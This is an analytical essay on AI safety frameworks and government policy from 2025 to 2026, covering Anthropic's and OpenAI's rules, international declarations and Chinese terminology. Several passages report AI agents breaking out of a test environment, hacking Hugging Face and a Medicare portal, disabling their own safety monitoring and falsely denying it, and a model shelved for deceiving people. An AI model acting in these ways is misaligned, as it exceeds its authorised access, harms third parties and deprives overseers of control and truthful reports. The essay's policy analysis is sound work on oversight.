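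Google DeepMind added deception by AI models to the risks in its safety framework in February 2025. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) described the concern as models that might one day trick people into giving up control. The third version of the *Frontier Safety Framework* called its thresholds for misalignment exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and did not say what level of risk the company would accept. In April 2026 the company merged its treatment of misalignment with that of the automation of AI research, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. The analysis welcomes the new version's stricter security rules but finds that the company still relies on its own judgement, with little outside accountability.

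By then all three companies had set thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, a capability Anthropic and OpenAI had not singled out in the first versions of their rules. With these thresholds, a company can try to measure the "intelligence explosion" that White House officials doubted in 2016.

### Pausing, if others do

The boldest part of the early frameworks was a promise to stop work under certain conditions. Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy. Anthropic kept a version of this promise until it rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026.

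Anthropic's new policy has two columns of safeguards. One lists what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do. The other lists what the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

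Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations:

- It has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and there is clear evidence that no rival will have one soon. It must then make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay as needed for as long as it believes it has a significant lead.
- There is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then match their precautions, and delay until it does.

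If three companies were within two months of each other and one of them was careless, neither of Anthropic's promises would apply, because Anthropic would have no significant lead and not all of its rivals would be careful. For cases the two promises do not cover, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing. Yet this scenario is a fair description of a race, and it is where a pause would be hardest and most valuable. OpenAI's 2018 Charter has the same gap, because its promise to stop competing applies only when the rival is careful.

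The argument for the change is stronger than critics tend to acknowledge. A promise that a company would break under pressure falsely reassures outsiders, and Anthropic is right that total risk depends on all developers. In exchange, it took on new duties, including publishing a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If Anthropic justifies going ahead by saying that its rivals are no safer, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the decision. But every rival could make the same argument, and if they all accept it, no developer will stop.

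OpenAI had made a similar move ten months earlier. Fortune reported that it would consider releasing even a model with "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas it had previously ruled out anything above "medium". This slightly overstates the change, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also says that before relaxing its rules in this way, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, and judge that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Even so, OpenAI can now lower its own requirements in response to a careless rival.

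Google DeepMind's first framework was looser. If a model reached a threshold before safeguards were ready, the company would pause work or take other precautions. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

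Companies held models back in 2026. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed the release of its Mythos model for four months. Such delays were largely at managers' discretion, and the companies had loosened the promises that would have limited that discretion.

### Anthropic reaches its threshold

The best test of a framework so far is Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company as a whole can also meet the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate and automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

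Anthropic defines "twice" as two years' progress in one. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the threshold would be that same gain in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because twice the input does not usually bring twice the progress.

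By February 2026, Anthropic found it "increasingly difficult" to rule out with confidence that an earlier version of this threshold had been met. In July it narrowed the definition. If progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools kept it at the old rate, then AI has doubled the speed of research. Under the July definition, this does not meet the threshold. Anthropic said that it wanted to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace is not a sign of it.

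In August Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. In the example above, a factor of 1.97 would mean a gain of about 76 instead of 81, and nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell the two apart. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's researchers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the line by then. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking it had not.

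On 10 November Anthropic said in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's website, so one of the most important findings any developer has made under its own safety rules first appeared in a document for investors.

Outsiders cannot check the finding very well. A second report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said that publishing the evidence could help other developers go faster. That worry is legitimate and will recur, because evidence of how fast a lab is moving would often help its rivals catch up.

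The policy does not require Anthropic to stop if this line is crossed, but it does require the company to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, have AI search the logs for signs of trouble from people or AI systems, and submit its risk reports to at least one outside reviewer. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 technical staff to safety work (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The policy had not clearly required these steps. Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reported that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents these measures as voluntary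 steps toward the legislation he wanted.

### The model OpenAI shelved

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a closed testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), and later extended its monitoring to every internal use in which models operate tools. By August it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the extra computing needed for the new monitoring at about 20%.

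On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra, its next model, was the first to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded by strengthening the safeguards for release. Its 2023 rules would have allowed release only if safeguards reduced the remaining risk to "medium".

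Later that month, OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. The Journal reported that it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

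OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behavior, whereas it had held back GPT-2 in 2019 because of what people might do with it. OpenAI was now treating alignment as an ordinary test of whether a product is ready, roughly as developers had hoped in their 2023 posts, and it gave up a planned release in a very competitive autumn as a result. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, said the company's stricter requirements were slowing releases.

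OpenAI's commercial interest also partly favored the decision, since few customers want software that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. The company chose the tests, set the pass mark and interpreted the results itself. Deception is not among the three main categories of danger in its published framework, so readers could not have predicted the decision from that document. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and began letting four outside groups, including METR and Apollo Research, assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes this work.

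### How outsiders grade the companies

The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the summer edition, AI experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including current harms and information sharing. Grades run from A (4.0 points) to F.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
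| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The top three companies scored at least a full grade better for their frameworks than for existential safety, and Anthropic had the widest gap. They have written fairly good procedures for the dangers they chose to address, but have not persuaded the graders that they could control AI far more capable than today's.

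The leading developers' safety scores have barely changed. Anthropic scored 2.64 in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) and 2.66 a year later, while its models became far more capable. xAI's score fell from 1.23 to 0.65. The indicators changed between editions, so small differences in score mean little.

The grades call for some caution. The institute organised the 2023 letter that asked labs to pause, and a judge who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast is unlikely to give high grades. Any severity applies to all nine companies, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the grades. Microsoft and Amazon are missing. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. A company can also raise its grade by publishing more, and "information sharing" was the three leaders' best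 area.

### Dangers that do not fit

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that this limits the framework to specific dangers that somebody has already named and can measure. The objection has force, because the mass unemployment that OpenAI predicted in 2016 might well fail the last condition. It would be severe and measurable, but it would probably arrive over years, and governments could soften it.

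Company frameworks are even less suited to the gradual loss of control that British officials described in 2023, in which people hand over decisions until they cannot take them back. In that scenario, no single model crosses a threshold and each release looks much like the one before, so a company could pass every test in its framework every quarter while people lost control.

Developers could reply that a company is the wrong body to solve unemployment or the slow decline of human judgement, and that a framework that tried to cover every risk would not prevent any harm. This is a good argument for leaving out unemployment but a weaker one for leaving out persuasion, because the company builds the persuasive model and can test and change it.

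Precise categories let outsiders see when a company changes its position. Nobody could tell whether OpenAI had kept its 2023 promise to act as if the risks were existential, but METR could calculate a figure of 1.97 and argue with Anthropic about whether that was close enough to two. Critics could also compare versions of the policy to see which promises had been removed.

Anthropic's rules have become less specific since 2023, when it specified its tests in advance. In 2024 it replaced them with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from a threshold, because its best tests changed too often to be fixed beforehand. In 2026 it dropped its detailed lists of future safeguards as "overly rigid" and asked instead for a "strong argument" that risk is contained, though it admits that developers may disagree widely about what makes an argument good. Each change is reasonable on its own,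 since fixed tests go out of date and a bad test can be worse than none, but together they leave more of the decision to the judgement of employees who want to release the model.

A framework for individual models may not cover the danger that now worries Anthropic most. In October 2026, the company wrote that rules against deploying dangerous models might need to be supplemented by something that addresses the pace of research itself. It plans to publish a framework for that pace by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

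## Why did official concern fade in 2025 and return in 2026?

On 11 February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" rather than safety, the subject of an earlier conference. He argued that restricting AI now would paralyse a promising technology and unfairly help the companies already leading it. He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American firms. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, quotes the speech at length in its admiring account, *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*.

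The French hosts named the meeting the AI Action Summit. The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 nations signed its joint statement, but the United States did not. Britain, which had started the summit series at Bletchley, also declined. According to Kraus, the summit ended with twelve-figure investment pledges, and one commentator called it the "Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit".

Three days after Vance's speech, Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary, renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the institute's concerns as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". On the same day, ministers announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services.

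In June, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the centre some of its old testing work and the new diplomatic job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In July, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* said the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

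Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, took this position to the UN Security Council in September. "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," he said (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). In a statement held in the UN disarmament office's library, the US government called attempts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive". The next summit in the series, the AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Kratsios led the American delegation and repeated on the last day, before the leaders had issued their statement, that "we totally reject global governance of AI" (AFP, 2026, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*).

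### Less worry, or a narrower worry?

Officials might have written all this because they had stopped caring about severe risks, or because they still cared about some of them, which they now called security risks, and had dropped the rest. They removed the word "safety" but kept the testing for dangerous abilities, which they would probably have cut if they had lost interest in severe risks altogether.

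Official concern did not fade in Britain. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Hogarth's account was slightly inaccurate, because Kraus points out that the institute had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, but these were the topics furthest from catastrophe. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle (2025) wrote to the head of a parliamentary committee that risks might come not only from people misusing models but "from the models themselves". He cited Yoshua Bengio's scientific report and said that the country must not ignore such risks. His letter therefore included the possibility of losing control of AI, which his press release had left out.

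The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* raised a different concern, about the UK institute's partnership with the Ministry of Defence. It argued that frontier models have security flaws and could endanger the national security work they are meant to support. This objection would apply even if the UK institute tested for every catastrophic risk.

American officials also kept much of the old work. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presents the change as a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The Action Plan has sections on biosecurity, federal responses to AI incidents and testing frontier models for national security risks. Bullock's *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (2025) welcomed the plan's warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security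 risks in the near future". That is a clearer timeframe than any the governments at Bletchley had agreed on.

The plan was more hostile to other topics, and called for removing misinformation, climate change and diversity from the government's voluntary guidance on AI risk. *Trump's Plan for AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the guidance does not specifically mention misinformation. Kraus thinks many Republicans had come to hear "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy, which made them suspicious of any discussion of risk.

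American concern about loss of control fell. Trump rescinded Biden's executive order, which had listed "the evasion of human control" among the dangers that developers had to report on. Lutnick then told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Testers can demonstrate that a model helps somebody plan an attack, but a strict reading of "demonstrable" excludes a lasting loss of control because they cannot demonstrate one before it happens. British officials had in effect asked sceptics in 2023 to prove that catastrophe was impossible, and Lutnick moved the burden of proof back to the people who were worried.

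At the UN, Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" and grouped it with social equity and climate "catastrophism", according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

The Action Plan is hard to reconcile with this, because under one heading it calls for investment in "AI Interpretability, Control, and Robustness Breakthroughs". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards, said this investment was "at the heart" of the plan. It described the problem the investment addresses as a security risk, because even developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. A military has good reasons to want software it can understand, whether or not its leaders believe in superintelligence. So both the British and American governments narrowed their public descriptions of the danger, and the American government also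 ridiculed the most extreme part of it.

### Was it Trump?

The change of administration explains the American documents well, since the vice president, the commerce secretary and the science adviser all took the same position within eight months. It may also explain some of the silence from other governments. Kraus suggests that foreign leaders who were trying to calm disputes with Washington over tariffs and military aid had little reason to start another over AI. Trump had threatened tariffs in February 2025 in response to foreign taxes on American digital services, so these leaders had some reason to be cautious.

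Vance's speech almost certainly did not influence Britain's decision to rename its institute, even though the renaming came three days later. Ministers can hardly have arranged a new criminal misuse team, a partnership with the Home Office and a deal with Anthropic in that time, and the government had published its plan for AI-driven growth some weeks earlier. The American election may have influenced the decision.

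France's position changed before Trump's election, so the election cannot explain it. In the first half of 2022, the French government proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. By late 2023 it had joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for them, and the three governments wanted voluntary self-regulation so that European firms could compete in "the global race of AI". France also began planning its summit well before the American vote. When Vance arrived in Paris to shift the discussion from safety to opportunity, the French government had already made most of that shift.

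Kraus attributes the French turn to industry, particularly Mistral, a French AI start-up that raised 105 million euros in June 2023. One of its co-founders, Cédric O, had been the minister for digital affairs and a founding member of President Emmanuel Macron's party. He warned that the costs of complying with the AI Act "could kill Mistral". Macron had been courting technology companies since 2017, so he may have needed little persuading. By 2025 the commercial argument was stronger everywhere, with OpenAI claiming more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue.

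Rivalry with China had a similar effect in Washington. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model good enough to cause record losses in the shares of the chipmaker Nvidia, and one influential Trump donor called it "AI's Sputnik moment". But American officials had worried about China for years without giving up on safety. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips to China, but it also discussed AI with Xi Jinping, and the two governments agreed to limit the use of AI in nuclear decisions. Rivalry gives a government a reason to hurry, but doesn't require it to call existential risk an ideology.

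Each of these explanations has to account for why concern returned in 2026, when the causes they name were still present. Trump was still president, China was still competing, the companies were richer, and Mistral still needed customers. Concern returned in most of the capitals where it had faded, though much less in the White House, as one would expect if the administration's own views had caused the American part of the decline. Elsewhere, the four pressures seem to have reduced concern because there was little to counter them. Governments had spent 2023 hearing about disasters that might happen, and none happened in the next two years.

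### Agents that went where nobody sent them

In June 2026 an AI agent built by OpenAI breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks by itself. According to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) in Information Age, the government did not learn of the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

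The Hugging Face breach, also by OpenAI's models, followed in July. By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. In *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), ABC News reported that the company thought this could be "benign" over-persistence but admitted it had no satisfying explanation.

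People regained control in all these cases, and an agent that is too persistent with a task is far from a machine that nobody can switch off. But an agent that leaves its test environment, breaks into somebody else's computers or turns off a monitor shows a little of both the tendency and the ability that British officials had thought a loss of control would require. The broad agreement in early 2025 that existing systems could not cause such a loss is also less reassuring now that systems have improved and started to ignore boundaries.

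Incident counts are a poor way to judge which company is the most dangerous. OpenAI counted and published its own failures, and a developer that doesn't disclose its failures will appear to have had none.

The American government also acted in June, before the summit at Évian, when it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models on national security grounds. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, said the same month that the administration was still sceptical of international frameworks but saw "potential benefits" in working with other countries on some threats. The phrase "real-world harms" in the title is close to Lutnick's "demonstrable risks", and officials who wanted proof of such risks were now getting some.

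### Insiders ask for a slower pace

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems increasingly do the research themselves.

Signatories of the 2023 pause letter wanted labs to stop immediately for at least six months. The employees made a milder request, for the means to slow down later. This addressed a weakness in the earlier proposal, because a pause among rivals holds only if each can check that the others have stopped, and in 2023 nobody had a good way to do that. These employees worked for the companies that would have to slow down, and often owned shares in them.

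In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown himself, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. None of the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed the pause letter three years earlier. In November Amodei set out the legislation he wanted in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

- mandatory risk assessments and testing by outsiders;
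- evaluators who work inside the labs;
- government power to block risky training;
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

He still opposed a general pause.

The waiting period is the most original of these ideas. Suppose a lab needs twelve months to build each new model with the help of the last one. A 90-day wait makes the cycle about a quarter longer, which is inconvenient but tolerable. If automation later cuts the cycle to one month, the same wait stretches it to four, and the lab gets through three generations a year instead of twelve. A fixed delay therefore slows development slightly at an ordinary pace but greatly during an "intelligence explosion", when people would most need the time. In practice, though, somebody has to decide when a model is "much stronger", and a US law would not slow down a developer in China.

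David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, dismissed the November plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that big companies were asking for rules that would protect them from competitors. Vance had made much the same objection in Paris 21 months earlier. The objection is fair to raise about the first three proposals, because a start-up may not be able to afford inspectors and risk assessments. It fits the waiting period less well, since the companies with the strongest models would bear nearly all of that burden.

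Other critics thought the chief executives were asking for too little. Aguirre (2026), who runs the Future of Life Institute, said in the institute's *Statement* that companies had "already lost control of their products". He wanted governments to license AI systems before anyone developed them, prosecute executives whose systems caused significant harm, shut non-compliant firms out of their markets, and halt work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with little or no human involvement.

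### The Norwegian and Finnish call, clause by clause

Governments gave their own answer in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a one-page appeal organised by Norway and Finland. It came out on 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly.

The leaders begin with the benefits of AI and then say that the rapid development of frontier models poses "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". They return to the word "safety", which Vance, Kyle and Lutnick had avoided, and keep "security", which had replaced it.

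As evidence, they cite recent cases of "capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards," "exploiting vulnerabilities" and getting into real-world systems without permission. They do not mention Hugging Face, Medicare or OpenAI, but the description fits both breaches. They then appeal to authority, as Ursula von der Leyen and Rishi Sunak did in 2023, by saying that leading scientists and executives are warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks.

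The principle is a single sentence. AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control". The leaders then ask for three things.

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, "including mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", and give qualified evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and help countries in every region to get expertise and trusted evaluations.
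3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, make verification possible and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The first request is oddly addressed, because a company can promise to test its models but only a government can make testing mandatory, and the leaders did not say that they would. A rule about testing before deployment would also not have prevented the breach that was probably the leaders' best evidence, since OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had them.

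The second request in the call, which Albanese signed, fits the facts much better. If governments and companies had shared incident reports in June, Australian officials would have heard about their own portal before September.

The third request is the most ambitious but also the most cautiously worded. It is only to explore creating an institution, which would call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold but would not stop the model. Even a meeting would have had some value. Seven weeks later, Anthropic disclosed in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed its own threshold for automating AI research, and there was no international body that could ask what the finding meant.

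The leaders did not mention extinction, recursive self-improvement or a date. A week later, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute responded to the call by demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement.

The text carries 22 signatures from 20 states and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The states included Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Journalists and campaigners have counted these first signatories differently. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counts 21 countries and the Commission, while Aguirre counts 22 countries. By 20 November the number had grown to 32 states and the Commission, according to UN News in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks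 outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

The signatories were a wide range of countries for a text that was two months old. But as Stanciuc pointed out, the first list did not include the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India. Most of the developers whose models had caused the alarm were in the United States and China. A government that hosts no leading lab gives up very little when it asks labs to submit to testing. This is one reason not to assume that all 32 governments that signed would make sacrifices for safety.

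The day after the call appeared, Trump told the General Assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in what he called "super intelligence". Hours later Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, offered Britain as an "honest broker" for "a single set of global principles and standards". Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* said this put him on "a collision course" with Trump. Burnham had not signed the call, perhaps because signing one side's text would have made him less useful to the other as a broker.

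### Paris again, with the companies in the room

Macron had hosted the summit at which safety lost priority, and on 9 November 2026 he hosted a meeting to make it a priority again. France, Japan and Britain, all absent in September, signed the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

The Dutch government published the same text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which lists nine states and nine companies as signatories. In *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026), Stanciuc counted six states and ten companies a day after the meeting. The tenth company was the Japanese firm Sakana AI. By 20 November, 17 states and ten developers had signed. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed, but Google and Meta did not. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, joined the discussion but did not sign.

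Mistral's signature is notable because French concern for the company had been the best explanation for the turn of 2023. Mistral still wanted light rules, but the declaration required very little of it that would cost money. Developers agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", with the further qualification "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". In September, governments writing on their own had used the word "mandatory". In 2023, too, texts that companies had to accept were milder than the speeches of leaders who spoke for themselves.

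In other respects the Paris text is the stronger of the two. It names "loss of control" and attributes it to "growing autonomy or model misalignment". Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models, "including during training and internal use", a period the September call had not covered. They also acknowledged the risk of abliteration, a technique for stripping the safeguards out of a model whose files anyone can download. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised the need for clear legal responsibility when an AI system does large-scale damage, including across borders. The text also includes a commitment to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this requires nothing of companies where no such standards exist.

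The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak. Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk, so a company can sign it and still decide for itself how much risk to accept. The sixteen companies that made commitments at Seoul in 2024 had at least agreed to state their limits.

### Burnham and the machine that builds itself

On 30 November Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that he wanted to start "a new conversation about AI". He quoted a letter dated the day before, in which officials at the AI Security Institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could improve itself without any human involvement. They also believed, with high uncertainty, that on the current course AI "could advance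 faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. The transcript is in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), by the MP who had questioned him.

The institute had supposedly turned away from such matters in February 2025. Its letter is the best evidence that the British change was mostly in name. Burnham credited Sunak, a political opponent, with creating the institute.

The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out his principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and four guardrails on which he wanted international agreement. The first is that AI "does what we want", and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The scientists who signed the mild open letter of 2015 had asked for this in nearly the same terms. The second is that developers should tell governments and the public about the risks and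 report incidents quickly. The third is that independent experts should check developers' work, and Burnham told the committee that these experts might be "embedded within the AI labs". The fourth is that AI should serve good purposes and stay out of the hands of bad actors. Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" along these lines.

He also announced that the latest budget had put another £500 million into a package that included testing frontier AI, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils. It is unclear from this how much will go to the danger he had just described. He set up a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair.

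Burnham mixed evidence that criminals are using AI with evidence about whether AI will escape human direction by improving itself. For the first, he cited an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays British benefits, that appeared to have used AI tools. He also said that the authorities had received more reports of AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months together. Those are good reasons for better cyber defences, but they are not evidence about the second question. For that he relied on his institute's letter and on conversations with people at the labs, some of whom had told him that "intervention is needed". He had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier. Byrne reminded him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on this subject.

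### How the wording changed between 2023 and 2026

The documents of 2023 relied mostly on what experts expected, because there was little other evidence. In September 2026 the leaders could point to things that had happened. This is an improvement because anyone can investigate a breach, unlike a forecast. The improvement is limited, however, because the largest claim of the year, about recursive self-improvement, is still a prediction, and the companies own most of the data that could test it.

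Recursive self-improvement is also the oldest idea in these documents. A 2016 White House report described an "intelligence explosion" as a dystopian vision and concluded that such worries should have little effect on policy at the time. Sunak did not use the term in his main speech on AI risk. In 2026, a British prime minister called recursive self-improvement a "dangerous tipping point" that the world was approaching, after his officials had told him that they could not say how far it would go.

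Meanwhile, the word "control" has replaced "extinction". The one-sentence statement of May 2023 warned of extinction without saying how AI might cause it. The 2026 texts describe the possibility that people would no longer direct these systems, but are vague about what would follow. Norway, Finland and their co-signatories referred to "serious risks", the text drafted in Paris to "cascading systemic risks", and the British institute to "potentially significant consequences for harm". None of these phrases makes clear whether the harm would be as limited as a data leak or as severe as human extinction.

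The change has made agreement easier. A leader can insist on human control without saying how likely a catastrophe is, and nobody campaigns against human control. Even Trump, after meeting Xi Jinping that month, spoke of "joint guardrails", and Burnham deliberately repeated the word "guardrails". But a government that has not said how bad the outcome could be has also not said how much it would be worth giving up to avoid it. Ministers can sign the same statement whether they have in mind a nuisance or the end of civilisation, and their disagreement will emerge when somebody proposes to stop a training run.

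Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan objected to the emphasis on capability in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published on 10 November 2026. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this ends in superintelligence. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They think how fast AI affects the world will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on how capable the models are. They want governments to reform institutions, and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

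Their argument about speed is persuasive for jobs and medicine, where a hospital may take years to adopt a tool that works today. It is less persuasive for the incidents that revived official concern. Medicare had not adopted the agent that broke into its portal, and slow adoption does not protect an institution from software it never chose to use. The events of 2026 do support their remedy, however. A better-defended portal might have kept the agent out, regardless of progress in frontier research. The Australian government waited a long time to learn of the incident because of a failure of reporting, which limits on the models' abilities would not have fixed.

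## How has China described these risks, and do Chinese and American officials mean the same thing?

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the distinction is hard to express in Chinese. When Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the old and new names had the same Chinese translation. TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, used *anquan* in the titles of both the generative AI document it published in early 2024, which its English translators called "security requirements", and the "safety" framework it published that September.

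An official who calls for AI *anquan* may be worried about a faulty model, a criminal user, a hostile foreign government or unrest at home, and is often worried about several at once.

### What *anquan* has covered since 2017

The State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, mainly to make China the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council described dangers to social order, warning that AI could disrupt employment, invade privacy, and affect economic security and social stability. It wanted AI's development to be safe, reliable and controllable, and expected the government to control it.

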